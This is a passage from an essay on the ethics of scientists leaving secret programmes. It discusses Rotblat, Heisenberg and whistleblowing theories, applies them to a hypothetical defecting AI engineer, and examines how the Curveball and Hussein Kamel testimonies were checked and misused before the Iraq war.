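The chief of intelligence at Los Alamos responded with a thick file alleging that Rotblat planned to return to England, then parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. *Rotblat Account*, which reprints much of his 1985 article about these events, describes how he refuted the file by checking its dates, although he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so they agreed he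 would say he was worried about his wife. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944, and on the way a box containing his research notes and letters disappeared from a train. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the United States did not let him back in until 1964 because of the spying accusation.

The project tested its first bomb seven months after he left, and nothing suggests that his absence delayed it. His silence may have mattered more. He wrote that many of his colleagues had joined mainly because of Germany, but he could not give them his reason for leaving, which was that this motive no longer applied. But he might not have persuaded many of them. The reasons they gave him for staying, both before and after he left, were mostly curiosity about whether the bomb would work, the American lives it might save in the war with Japan, and fear for their careers. He thought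 most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Rotblat did not publish his reasons until 1985, and he admitted that his account left out parts of the story. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein 2012) reports the view of his biographer Andrew Brown that the project pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality. Groves feared that foreigners would carry secrets home after the war, and he was quarrelling with the British about French scientists who wanted to visit Paris. Chadwick therefore had an interest in removing members of his team who were not British. But Wellerstein notes that the quarrel over the French scientists surfaced in December 1944, and the Department of Energy dates Rotblat's request to leave to November. If both dates are right, the quarrel does not explain why he asked to leave, though it may explain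 why officials let him go.

Rotblat's motive also depends on which event led him to leave. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner in March, so the news about Germany is the more likely cause. That also fits his reason for joining, since he had accepted the bomb as a deterrent to Hitler and objected once it could no longer serve that purpose.

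After the war Rotblat ran nuclear physics at Liverpool and, according to Brown, taught students who he knew would work on the British bomb. In 1949 he moved to a London medical college because he wanted to decide for himself how his research was used. He helped to found an association of atomic scientists, which sent an exhibition about nuclear energy around Britain by train, and then the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. In *Societal Verification* (1993) he proposed making it a legal duty to report violations of a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and in his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* he said that scientists have a duty to expose harmful research that governments or companies conceal, even if the consequences for them are severe. By the 1990s, at least, he did not think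 that leaving was enough.

The United States was not a closed state, but its officials suspected Rotblat of spying and let him leave only if he kept his reasons to himself. A closed state would probably do at least as much. Other parts of his case do not apply to closed states. A closed state that suspected one of its own weapons scientists of spying would hardly have let him leave, and the Americans did not have Rotblat's wife in their power. After August 1945 the bomb was public knowledge, so he could campaign against it without revealing any secrets. A scientist who leaves a programme that is still secret cannot object to it in public without disclosing that it exists.

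### Clean hands

Arendt reports that Germans who had kept their posts under Hitler accused those who withdrew of thinking only of "the salvation of their precious souls". The accusers had an interest in making this complaint, but it still deserves an answer. If a laboratory will produce the same weapon with or without a particular scientist, her resignation makes her feel better but leaves the people the weapon threatens no safer, and she may have given up the chance to help them.

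In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976), Williams replied that whether a refusal is self-indulgent depends on what the person cares about. The same resignation is self-indulgent if a scientist resigns because she likes to think of herself as pure, but not if she resigns because the weapon is for killing people. Arendt argued that refusal can have effects when enough people join in, since no government could survive if its officials withheld their support. Fifty years after Hiroshima, Hans Bethe called on scientists everywhere to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Rotblat read the appeal out in his Nobel lecture and remarked that the arms race would be over if all scientists complied.

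But scientists rarely withdraw together, as James Franck found when he resigned in 1933, and a scientist who leaves secretly cannot even set an example. Williams's reply also defends her motive without showing that she has done enough. If her concern really is for the people the weapon threatens, she should be willing to help them in other ways that require only a reasonable sacrifice. The critics are wrong to call a departure worthless because it saves nobody, but they are right that someone who could easily do more has little reason to be satisfied with leaving.

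### Planck's advice to stay

Other critics think a principled scientist does harm by leaving, because the programme loses someone who might have restrained it. In 1933 Werner Heisenberg, then a professor in Leipzig, considered resigning over the dismissal of Jewish colleagues and asked Max Planck, the senior figure in German physics, for advice. As Heisenberg recalled in *Physics and Beyond*, a memoir first published in German in 1969, Planck had met Hitler and found it impossible to reason with him. Planck thought the public would never hear the true reason for a resignation. Heisenberg would then have to emigrate, and would take a job abroad that a dismissed colleague needed more. If he stayed, he would have to make one compromise after another, but he could gather young scientists around him who would help rebuild the country after the catastrophe.

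Heisenberg reconstructed this dialogue from memory more than thirty years later, when many people were asking why he had stayed. He had sounded more hopeful in a letter to Max Born in June 1933, reporting that Planck had an assurance from Hitler that the government would do nothing further to harm science. The government did do further harm, and in 1937 an SS newspaper attacked Heisenberg as a "white Jew" because he defended modern physics. He kept his post, trained students and later worked on the uranium project.

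Planck advised Heisenberg to stay to preserve good science, which is easier to defend than staying in a weapons programme to slow it down. A professor can teach honest physics under a bad government and contribute little to its crimes, but a weapons scientist usually has to keep contributing in order to keep her influence. Lepora and Goodin accept that such contributions can be justified. They hold that contributing to a wrong remains wrong in itself but may be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good.

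It is seldom clear that staying will achieve any such good. Vladimir Pasechnik ran his own institute and, by his account, repeatedly tried and failed to move some of its research to civilian purposes. Arendt thought the argument from the lesser evil had helped the Nazis, because officials reasoned that refusing each new measure against Jews would make things worse, and so accepted them all until nothing worse was possible. She warned that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil. Her warning is most persuasive when a scientist cannot name anything that staying has prevented. Arendt did allow that staying might have made political sense if it had led to an early attempt to overthrow Hitler.

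In *The Virtues of Exit* (2017), the political theorist Jennet Kirkpatrick argues that people who leave have not necessarily given up on politics, and that leaving can be a political act that changes the place they left. Her examples include Thoreau's move to Walden Pond, people who escaped from slavery in the American South, and exiled dissidents who kept their influence at home. Escape from slavery is the strongest example, because each person who escaped took their labour away from an owner, and some became leading campaigners for abolition. Frederick Douglass was one of them, and he had no duty to stay and restrain his owner.

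Her argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that scientists lose their influence when they emigrate. It is a weaker defence of a scientist who leaves and then says nothing, since exiles like Douglass kept their influence by speaking. The argument for staying therefore succeeds only when a scientist has real power inside the programme and would lose more of it by leaving than she could gain abroad. Alibek had more power than almost anyone in Biopreparat, yet he did more to expose it after moving to the United States than he had done to restrain it while he worked in Moscow.

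### When leaving is enough

Leaving without doing anything more looks sufficient when all of these conditions hold:

- **She stopped promptly.** She left, or at least stopped the work, soon after she understood what it was for, and has not resumed it for somebody else.
- **Her past work no longer matters much.** She was junior, others had the same results, or the programme has moved on to other methods.
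- **She could not have restrained the programme by staying.** She had no real influence over it, or had tried to use her influence and failed.
- **She has no useful help left to give at a reasonable cost.** The people who could act already know what she knows, or she could tell them only by putting others in serious danger.

A technician who worked out the purpose of a Biopreparat institute after a year, found a job in a hospital and later emigrated would probably meet all of these conditions if Western governments already knew about the network. Alibek, who spent seventeen years in the programme, would not. Rotblat asked to leave as soon as he learned that Germany had no bomb programme, and he had no say in how the Americans would use theirs. But his experiments at Liverpool had already helped to persuade two governments that a bomb would work, and leaving Los Alamos could not undo that.

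## When does a researcher who has left owe disclosure too?

A scientist who has left a programme and stopped helping it may still know that it is putting people in danger. Philosophers base a duty to disclose this on the harm a warning would prevent, her complicity, the general duty to rescue people in danger, or the duty to repair damage she helped cause. Nearly all this work is about employees still in their jobs, and leaving affects each argument differently.

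Consider an engineer at an AI laboratory in Beijing. Officials let her attend a conference in Singapore, and while she is there she decides not to go back. Her parents and brother live in China, and her manager vouched for her when she applied to travel. She might know any of these things:

- She did ordinary commercial work, making a chatbot cheaper to train, at a company that behaves no worse than its competitors.
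- The company has concealed a serious accident. Hospitals use one of its AI agents to adjust drug doses, and a fault in it killed several patients last year. The company repaired the system at those hospitals and told the families that the deaths were natural, but other hospitals still use the faulty version. The engineer helped to train it.
- The army is using her work in a weapon. She wrote planning software for warehouse robots, which now runs in drones that choose and attack people without a human approving each strike. She found out two months before the conference and kept improving the software until she left.

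The engineer is imaginary, and so are all the numbers below.

### Preventing harm

Richard De George, an American philosopher of business, set out the best-known conditions for whistleblowing. He was writing about engineers at large companies such as Ford, whose Pinto car had a fuel tank that could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his wording. An engineer may go public about a dangerous product if:

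1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has told her superiors; and
3. they have not acted, and she has tried every other channel in the company, including the board of directors.

She has a duty to go public if, in addition:

4. she has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity "will in fact prevent the threatened serious harm".

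De George wrote for companies whose staff could complain without losing their passports. In a closed state, a scientist who complains to her superiors tells the people who control her travel that she is unhappy. On a strict reading, De George would not have permitted Pasechnik to tell the British about the Soviet plague programme until he had taken his objections to the top of the organisation running it. A more sensible later version, taught at TU Delft in the Netherlands, requires a scientist to use internal procedures only as far as the danger to others "and her own safety make reasonable". Madeleine Kenyon similarly criticises De George in *Repercussions and responsibility*, pointing out that managers can use an internal report to silence the concern and still punish the person who raised it.

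Now that the engineer has left, she can complain to her managers from a hotel in Singapore without risk to herself. If they did not know about the faulty dosing system, she ought to write to them, since they could warn the hospitals faster than anybody else. But an internal complaint is meant to give a company the chance to correct itself, and her managers already know about the fault and have chosen to hide it. A letter would mainly give them time to delete records and alert the authorities, who could visit her parents before she had told anyone else.

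Leaving also makes the fourth condition harder to meet. She has lost access to the company's files, and carrying copies through the airport could have broken the law on exports or state secrets. But she remembers which hospitals had deaths, on what dates and with which version of the system, and an inspector could check this against hospital records. The TU Delft version allows for this, because it accepts evidence that is accessible as well as evidence she has with her.

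The engineer may be wrong, as Houtermans partly was about the German bomb, so she should separate what she saw from what she heard and say how sure she is. But the chance of error isn't a good reason to say nothing until she is certain.

Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the version still in use is dangerous. If it is, about 40 more patients will die unless someone warns the hospitals, and she puts the chance that they would act on her warning at 25 per cent. Her warning would therefore save an expected 0.6 × 0.25 × 40 = 6 lives. If she is wrong and the hospitals act anyway, they will switch off a working system, and perhaps four patients will die. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.4 lives, which leaves an expected net gain of 5.6 lives.

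Under De George's fifth condition, she has no duty to speak in this example. The chance that her warning would prevent the deaths is only 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 per cent, which is not strong evidence that it will. The TU Delft version requires only that disclosure would "(probably)" prevent the harm at reasonable cost, but a 15 per cent chance doesn't meet that test either. Such a strict condition makes some sense for an employee, because it spares her from ruining her career for a small chance of success, but much less for someone who has already given up the job and is out of the company's reach.

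Another objection is that her knowledge becomes less useful over time. A training method that was secret in September may be common practice by the next summer, and her memories become less exact. In the hospital example, if half of the hospitals replace the faulty system before she speaks, each figure halves and the expected gain falls to 2.8 lives. This is a reason to speak early, and someone who waits two years and then says her information is out of date is partly to blame for that. Some knowledge stays relevant much longer than expected, as Mirzayanov's warning about nerve agents did. A fact such as "this programme exists" or "these patients died because of a fault" usually goes out of date more slowly than technical detail and is less useful to anyone who wants to copy the work.

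### Complicity in the wrong

Michael Davis, an American philosopher who works on engineering ethics, thought that De George's approach does not fit the people we usually call whistleblowers. His main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly had opposed the launch in January 1986, in which all seven astronauts died, and he later testified to a presidential commission. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, uses this testimony to test his own theory against what he calls the standard one. Boisjoly was a classic whistleblower, but the harm had already happened when he testified. Davis also thought that whistleblowers seldom stop what they report, and that they suffer so much for reporting it that an ordinary duty to prevent harm would rarely require them to do so.

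Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis misunderstood it or misread his cases. Boisjoly's testimony, for instance, could still prevent a second accident, and NASA did redesign the faulty joint before it flew the shuttle again. But even if the shuttle programme had closed the day after the disaster, it would still seem wrong for him to help his employer hide the cause.

Davis based the duty on complicity instead. In Kenyon's paraphrase, a person must blow the whistle when she knows of the wrong through her involvement in an organisation, is a voluntary member of it, and believes that what it does is morally wrong. She must also believe that her involvement contributes to the problem, which is likely to continue if she doesn't report it. These beliefs must be justified and true. Davis sets no conditions about whether reporting would succeed or how much it would harm her.

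According to Jing's *Speaking Truth to Power?* (2024), this theory holds that a member ought to disclose a wrong if doing so can keep her from being complicit in it. If leaving has already ended her complicity, she no longer needs to disclose for that reason. The theory was meant to explain why more people have a duty to speak, but it may excuse a researcher who resigns and moves abroad.

Whether Davis's theory requires the engineer to disclose after she leaves depends on whether her contribution really ended. Her software still runs in the hospitals and the drones, so in that sense she is still contributing. Disclosure would not by itself remove it from either, but her silence may help the wrong to continue. Her silence clearly does so in the hospital case, because other hospitals will keep using the faulty system only until someone tells them. But the army would probably keep using the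 drones even if foreigners knew about them. The theory therefore gives her a clear duty to disclose the accident and a doubtful one to disclose the weapon, even though the weapon may be the greater wrong.

Davis's requirement of voluntary membership also raises an objection about promises. The engineer joined the company freely and signed a secrecy agreement, so she seems to owe it her silence. The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that keeping a promise is a real duty, but that a more important duty can outweigh it in a particular case.

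If she did only ordinary commercial work, nothing outweighs her promise. Leaving the country does not release her from it any more than resigning would, so she ought to keep the company's training methods to herself. If she knows about the accident, her duty to the patients clearly outweighs the promise. One could even argue that the promise does not cover the accident at all, because a company cannot gain a right to someone's help in hiding deaths by having her sign a contract. On either view, the promise still covers everything the hospitals don't need to know.

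A promise to the state is harder to dismiss, since every government has some secrets that it is right to keep. Bellaby (2017), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, accepts that intelligence agencies need some secrecy to succeed but adds that too much of it has allowed significant abuse. His point applies to armies as well. The engineer's promise gives her a good reason not to reveal where the drones are based, but a much weaker reason to hide that they attack people without human approval. The promise also carries less weight if refusing to make it would have put her at serious risk.

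The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola treat whistleblowing as an institutional duty that comes with a person's job. *Is whistleblowing a duty?* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2018) describes it as part of the normal practices through which an organisation answers for its conduct. Their later survey, *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019), contrasts this "Deontic" view with an "Extrema Ratio" view, on which whistleblowing is an extraordinary last resort for an individual conscience. They think the two views work best together. On the Deontic view, anyone at the laboratory who noticed the dosing fault should have reported it that week as an ordinary part of the job.

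This is a good description of what an honest company would expect from its staff. It fits the engineer less well once she has left, because she no longer holds the office that the duty belongs to, and Bocchiola and Ceva, in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, want to entrust oversight mainly to an institution's members. Jing adds that the approach relies on organisations that are already fairly transparent, unlike the KGB and the CIA. Bocchiola and Ceva's view could be extended to former staff, though, since an accountant who resigns still has to answer for the books she signed. The engineer would then owe an account of her own work on the dosing system, but not of everything she saw at the company.

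### Rescue and exile

Suppose a cleaner at the laboratory read about the faulty dosing system in a discarded memo. He did not build it, has no professional responsibility for it, and is not complicit in it. Most people would still think he should warn the hospitals if he could do so safely.

John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann explained such duties in *The Ethical Investor* (1972), a book about what universities should do when they own shares in harmful companies. They called their answer the Kew Gardens principle, after the part of New York where Kitty Genovese was murdered in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 of her neighbours had watched without helping, which later research showed to be greatly exaggerated. On this principle, a duty to help becomes stronger with:

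- need, or how serious the danger is;
- proximity, which mainly means knowing about it;
- capability, or being able to help without too much harm to oneself or to other duties; and
- last resort, or the absence of anyone else who is likely to help.

The engineer's duty to rescue becomes stronger when she leaves, because she can speak more safely in Singapore than she could in Beijing, and everyone else who knows about the fault may still be in China. The complicity theory suggests that her duty to disclose instead becomes weaker, since she is most complicit while she works there.

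Other witnesses weaken the duty only if they are likely to speak. If three of her colleagues have also left, each may assume that another has warned the hospitals, and the hospitals may hear from nobody. She should find out, if she can, whether anyone has warned them. Even if someone has, a second account can help people believe the first, as Alibek's did for Pasechnik's.

Ashwini Vasanthakumar, a political and legal theorist, applies similar reasoning to exiles in *The ethics of exile* (2021), arguing that they have responsibilities in the homelands they left. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, she starts with a minimal duty to assist the people left behind, which exiles can carry out as witnesses because they know the injustice first-hand. In her chapter *Exiles as Witnesses*, she calls them "capable bystanders" who can alert outsiders able to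 help. In an earlier article, *Epistemic Privilege and Victims' Duties to Resist their Oppression* (2016), she argued that victims are uniquely placed to help fellow victims because they know more about the injustice than anyone else. In a review of that article, *It Gets Worse Before It Gets Better*, Miller (2017) reports her view that being in a position to help is often enough to create a duty.

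The engineer is not a typical exile. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Vasanthakumar's exiles live outside their homeland, had to leave because of political pressure or turmoil, and remain politically oriented towards it. Nobody was persecuting her, and she may want nothing more to do with Chinese politics. But the duty is based on knowledge and the ability to help, and she has both.

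Vasanthakumar's argument also concerns only the people who stayed, including the hospital patients. If the army means to use the drones inside China, it covers their potential victims too. If the army means to use them in a foreign war, the researcher has only the general duty to rescue toward those victims.

Even if the engineer did only commercial work, she may have something to disclose on behalf of those who stayed. Outsiders know little about the travel controls, and without revealing any technology she could explain how officials told her she needed approval, whether they refused any colleagues, and what they said about families. Her duty to do so is modest at most, because she has no evidence that her account would change the policy, and a detailed account could identify the people she describes.

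The best evidence for the value of such testimony comes from much larger groups of people. Vasanthakumar's Aeon essay *To respect exiles, don't think of them as angels or demons* describes the Xinjiang Victims Database, which uses testimony from survivors, relatives and friends to document more than 12,000 victims of Chinese repression there. She credits exile testimony with helping to bring about a 2020 American law on the treatment of Uyghurs. But she warns that exiles can drown out people at home who have different complaints, and that foreign powers can use exiles for their own ends.

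That warning leads to the objection from loyalty, since the engineer might feel that exposing a Chinese company or the Chinese army to foreigners betrays her country. Loyalty is a reason to speak about the accident, because the people in danger are Chinese patients and silence protects only a company and perhaps some officials. The objection is much stronger for the weapon, because in a war a foreign army could use what she told it to kill Chinese soldiers, which was the complaint against people like Mayer. She may also suspect that the other side is building the same drones.

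She should take all this into account, but it does not show that the drones are acceptable. Alibek's work on germ weapons would have been wrong even if the Americans had been doing the same, as he believed. Loyalty is a better argument about what to disclose, since it gives her a good reason to reveal what the drones do but not how to defeat them.

### Who pays for her disclosure?

Leaving lowers the engineer's own danger but may shift it to her parents, her brother and the manager who vouched for her. This is the most serious objection to a duty to disclose, and it holds whichever theory one accepts. The case of Shahram Amiri, whose family was in Iran, shows how completely officials can control the relatives of a scientist who is abroad.

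Officials, not the engineer, would be to blame for anything they did to her family, but that doesn't protect her brother. She can foresee the danger, and a person choosing between two acts should consider how other people are likely to respond.

Another reply is that if threats to an emigrant's family cancelled her duty to disclose, governments would learn to silence every emigrant this way. That is a good reason for other governments to protect relatives and to respond when officials punish them, but it hardly justifies requiring one woman to sacrifice her brother in the hope of discouraging the next threat.

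She ought to count only the danger that speaking adds. Suppose her brother has a 10 per cent chance of losing his job because she did not come home, and a 30 per cent chance if she also discloses the accident. Speaking then adds 20 percentage points, and she cannot avoid the first 10 by keeping quiet. If she can warn the hospitals without officials learning that the warning came from her, speaking may add almost nothing. The added danger may also be small for a well-known defector whose relatives the state has already punished as far as it is likely to. But going public adds a great deal of danger for an engineer whose absence officials still regard as a private decision.

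The wording of the standard theory matters here. In Kenyon's paraphrase, the duty to disclose holds only if the risk to the whistleblower's own wellbeing is reasonable. In TU Delft's version, disclosure must come "at reasonable cost (all things considered)". The difference is small for an employee who would bear most of the harm herself, but it may decide whether the engineer has a duty to disclose, because she is fairly safe and her brother is not. TU Delft's version is clearly better because it also counts harm to him, and his job matters as much as hers.

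The strength of her duty also depends on how safe she is. Kenyon proposes a sliding scale, with a greater duty for people whose status protects them from severe consequences and a smaller one for people who are more exposed. Kenyon's examples are workers in ordinary companies who face prejudice because of their sex, race or income, but the idea fits emigrants well. An engineer with a permanent visa and a new job can take more risk than one whose permission to stay in Singapore expires on Friday and who might have to go home. The second engineer may reasonably wait until she has somewhere safe to live, although a long delay would endanger the patients in the hospitals.

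Vasanthakumar (2019), in *Recent Debates on Victims' Duties to Resist Their Oppression*, discusses the related complaint that requiring victims of injustice to resist it is too demanding and unfair. The complaint has less force for the engineer than for a refugee who has just escaped from a camp. The engineer chose to work for the company and earned a good salary there, while the patients had no such choice. If she has to carry more of the burden than a stranger does, the best reason is her own past work.

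### Repairing one's own work

Ross listed reparation separately from the duty to do good. Everyone has a duty to do good, but a duty of reparation rests on a wrong the person herself committed. Unlike a duty of rescue, it therefore remains when others are helping or the danger has passed. It can also require her to give up more, just as a driver who injures someone must do more for him than a passer-by must.

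Ross's version requires a wrongful act. The engineer committed one, or something close to it, when she kept improving the drone software for two months after learning what it was for. But she had trained the dosing system in good faith, and was to blame for its fault only if she had been careless. As the previous section argued, even a blameless person can have some duty to help undo a harm she contributed to. It seems reasonable that the more she was to blame, the more money, time and comfort she should give up to put things right.

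This duty is limited because the researcher's guilt increases what she must bear herself, but not what she may impose on her family. It does not entitle her to sacrifice her brother's job or her parents' safety. The rescue principle, by contrast, weighs everyone's burdens together, so the lives of 40 patients could outweigh her brother's job.

Reparation also leaves open what form the repair should take. Pasechnik turned to public health after his defection, and the engineer could likewise spend her career making medical software safer. That would be worthwhile, but it would mostly help others, and she owes repair first to the people her work has harmed or is endangering, as far as she can reach them. The hospitals that still use the faulty system need a warning, and the families of the dead patients need the truth about how they died, but someone who has left can't provide either without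 disclosing something.

That knowledge fades is a weak objection to this duty. Ten years later, every hospital may have replaced the system, so that a warning would no longer save lives, but the families will still have been lied to. The engineer will remember less by then, so she would do well to write down what she knows, with dates, as soon as she is safe, even if she has not yet decided to tell anyone.

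### Comparing the versions

The table covers cases in which disclosure would add no serious danger to her family. It lists the accident twice, once with the faulty system still in use and once after every hospital has replaced it.

| What she knows | De George | Davis | Rescue | Reparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial work | No duty, and no permission, because there is no serious harm | No duty | No duty, apart from a modest one to describe the travel controls | No duty |
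| Accident, faulty system still in use | Permission, and a duty if she has strong evidence that a warning would work | Duty | Strong duty | Duty, though a lighter one if she acted in good faith |
| Accident, faulty system gone | No duty | Duty, if lying to the families counts as a continuing wrong | No duty, unless the same fault could recur elsewhere | Duty to the families |
| Weapons use | Permission at most, because publicity would probably not stop it | Doubtful, because her silence may make no difference | Depends on whether anyone she tells could act | Duty to do something, though perhaps not to disclose |

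All the theories agree about ordinary commercial work. An engineer who believes that building ever larger models is dangerous in itself might be right, but she can argue this without disclosing company secrets. All the theories except De George's also agree about the faulty system that hospitals still use, and his differs only because it requires so much evidence that disclosure will succeed.

They disagree about the replaced system because they differ on the purpose of disclosure. For De George and under the rescue principle, disclosure is meant to change what happens to people, so there is no duty when it can't. For Davis and under the duty of reparation, it is also meant to put right the engineer's own relation to a wrong. One can test which view one holds by imagining that a journalist is about to publish the whole story of the accident without the engineer's help. If she now has no reason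 to speak, her duty came from the need for a warning, but if she should still tell the families what she did, it came at least partly from her own involvement.

The disagreement about the drones is mostly about facts. Western governments could demand inspections after Pasechnik's defection partly because the Soviet Union had signed a treaty against germ weapons. If the engineer's government has broken no comparable agreement, the people she tells may have no grounds to demand inspections, and some of them may build the same drones. Two people who accept the rescue principle could therefore disagree about whether she must speak, because one expects a public outcry to restrain the army and the other expects an arms race.

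The rescue principle is the best basic explanation of what a person owes after leaving. It shows why her duty can grow when she gets out, and it takes the danger to her family into account. Reparation explains why the engineer should make greater sacrifices than the cleaner. Once she has stopped work, complicity gives her a reason to speak only if her past work is still doing harm, which reparation already covers, or if her silence is doing harm, which rescue already covers.

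None of this settles what she should do if officials would certainly imprison her brother. If her warning would probably save 40 patients, she would help far more people by speaking, but she has duties to her brother that she does not have to strangers, and philosophers disagree about how much more weight she may give his freedom. Speaking would probably be morally permissible. If she stayed silent, it would be harsh to blame her, though the patients' families could still reasonably wish that she had told them.

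## Whom should a leaver tell, and how much?

The engineer in Singapore could warn the hospitals directly about the faulty dosing system, because they can act on her warning and have no reason to misuse it. A warning about a weapon has no such obvious recipient. Whoever hears it will decide whom to tell and which parts to repeat, and the leaver cannot take it back. Before the 2003 Iraq war, two Iraqis told foreigners about their country's weapons. One lied, and the American secretary of state repeated his story to the United Nations. The other told mostly the truth, and the American government repeated only part of it.

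### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, code-named Curveball, was an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making germ weapons in factories mounted on trucks, which inspectors could not find. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to explain the failure of American intelligence on Iraq, describes the effect of his claims in its *Case Study* (2005). Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on his interviews. American agencies had previously thought that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002, mainly because of Curveball, they stated with "high confidence" that it did.

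Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the mobile factories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, and the invasion began six weeks later. Investigators found none. Two captured trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen. Curveball had said he was present when an accident at one of the plants killed twelve workers in 1998, but travel records showed that he was not in Iraq at the time. His supervisors said they had fired him in 1995, the year his secret project supposedly began. At the main site he described, a six-foot wall would have blocked the trucks.

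Two foreign intelligence services had pointed out the wall in 2001. American analysts set the problem aside and speculated that the Iraqis might have built a temporary wall to fool satellites. They trusted Curveball because his account was detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already believed. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought its job was only to pass on his reports, so each office could assume another had checked him.

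Some officials had doubts. The only American to meet Curveball before the war, an official on loan to the CIA, noticed in May 2000 that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service warned the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a German representative told him over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up, but that the Germans would deny this if anyone asked. None of these doubts reached Powell. The CIA's director and deputy director later said they did not remember hearing any doubts about Curveball before the speech, though the division chief said he had raised the problem with both.

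The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) complained that the commission had not fully settled whether the White House had pushed too hard. Either way, the analysts accepted evidence that Iraq had weapons more readily than evidence that it did not, and they were less skeptical of a witness who said what they expected.

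### Hussein Kamel

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran Iraq's military industries, including its secret weapons programmes. In August 1995 he fled to Jordan. UNSCOM, the UN commission in charge of disarming Iraq, had already confronted the government with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. After Kamel left, the government had to assume he would tell everything. It released a large cache of documents and admitted that before the 1991 Gulf War it had made large quantities of germ agents and put some of them in bombs and missile warheads.

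Kamel's departure forced Iraq to disclose some of this before the inspectors had interviewed him. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, met him in Amman on 22 August, and UNSCOM's *Note for the File* on the meeting records that Ekeus was already looking forward to studying "documents from the farm". Iraq claimed that Kamel had hidden the documents on his own farm, which Kamel called a joke.

The record also shows how inspectors can test a witness, and how they can spoil his evidence. Maurizio Zifferero, of the International Atomic Energy Agency, showed Kamel a document about the nuclear programme without saying he thought it was a forgery. Kamel rejected it at once and pointed out mistakes. But when he said there had been very few missile warheads with germ agents, Ekeus asked, "25?", and Kamel said yes. His agreement added little, because Ekeus had supplied the number.

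Kamel also said, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed," which few people wanted to hear. He said Iraq had kept blueprints, moulds and two missile launchers so that it could start again. After the war, investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and its biological ones in 1991 and 1992.

According to Democracy Now!, President Bush and Powell both cited Kamel when they argued for war. They used him as proof that Iraq had hidden its weapons but left out his claim that the weapons no longer existed. FAIR, an American media watchdog, reported that this claim became widely known only when Newsweek obtained the record shortly before the invasion.

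Officials had some reason to doubt Kamel. He first said that the biological weapons were destroyed after inspectors arrived, then, when told that the inspectors had found no traces, said it was done before. He denied any part in the government's wrongdoing, which was absurd for a man in his position, and talked at length about why Iraq needed a new government. According to the Los Angeles Times (2003), Ekeus still thought in 2003 that many weapons had survived beyond the time Kamel gave. The New York Review of Books explains that Iraq had also kept no records of the destruction, so inspectors could not confirm it. But anyone who trusted Kamel about what Iraq had hidden should at least have reported his claim that the weapons were destroyed, with a warning about these doubts.

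Kamel could not correct the record himself. He returned to Iraq in February 1996, and members of his clan killed him within days.

### How to check a witness

A witness's account is stronger evidence when other people confirm it independently, when the people judging it can question him, and when he has little to gain from lying. Suppose officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that a secret factory exists. The probability that a witness would describe it is 90 per cent if it exists and 30 per cent if it does not. His account is therefore three times as likely if the factory exists, so it raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent. Matching accounts from two more equally reliable witnesses, independent of him and of each other, would raise the odds to 27:1, or about 96 per cent. If those two merely repeat his account, the probability stays at 75 per cent.

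American agencies attributed Curveball's story to several sources, but he supplied about 100 reports and each of the others supplied one. One of the other witnesses retracted his story after the war. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled another a fabricator in May 2002 but didn't withdraw his report, which ended up in Powell's speech. Photographs of a building were also treated as confirmation, but a CIA officer pointed out that they showed only that Curveball had been there, not that anybody had made weapons in it.

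Direct access matters because officials cannot question a written summary. German intelligence refused to let the CIA question Curveball or read the original transcripts, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. German officials later said in the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* that he had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them, and that Washington had exaggerated. This is hard to reconcile with the accident he supposedly witnessed. The Germans had reason to shift the blame, but without the transcripts nobody in Washington could check what he had said.

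A reward makes a false story more likely. If the witness in the example could get asylum by telling a good story, the chance that he would invent one might rise from 30 to 60 per cent. His account would then raise the odds only to 1.5:1, or 60 per cent. Before the war, a CIA officer noticed that Curveball had been more helpful when he needed help to settle in Germany, and the CIA later suspected that he had lied to get asylum. In a 2011 Guardian interview, reprinted by Common Dreams (2011), he said instead that he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. That explanation also deserves some suspicion, because it makes his motive sound nobler.

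Almost every genuine defector needs asylum and so has a motive to lie. If officials dismissed everyone with such a motive, they would have to dismiss people like Pasechnik too. Hosts can reduce the problem by giving a witness somewhere safe to live before they question her and making clear that her position does not depend on what she says. She can help by volunteering facts that make her less useful, such as the limits of what she saw.

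### Comparing the recipients

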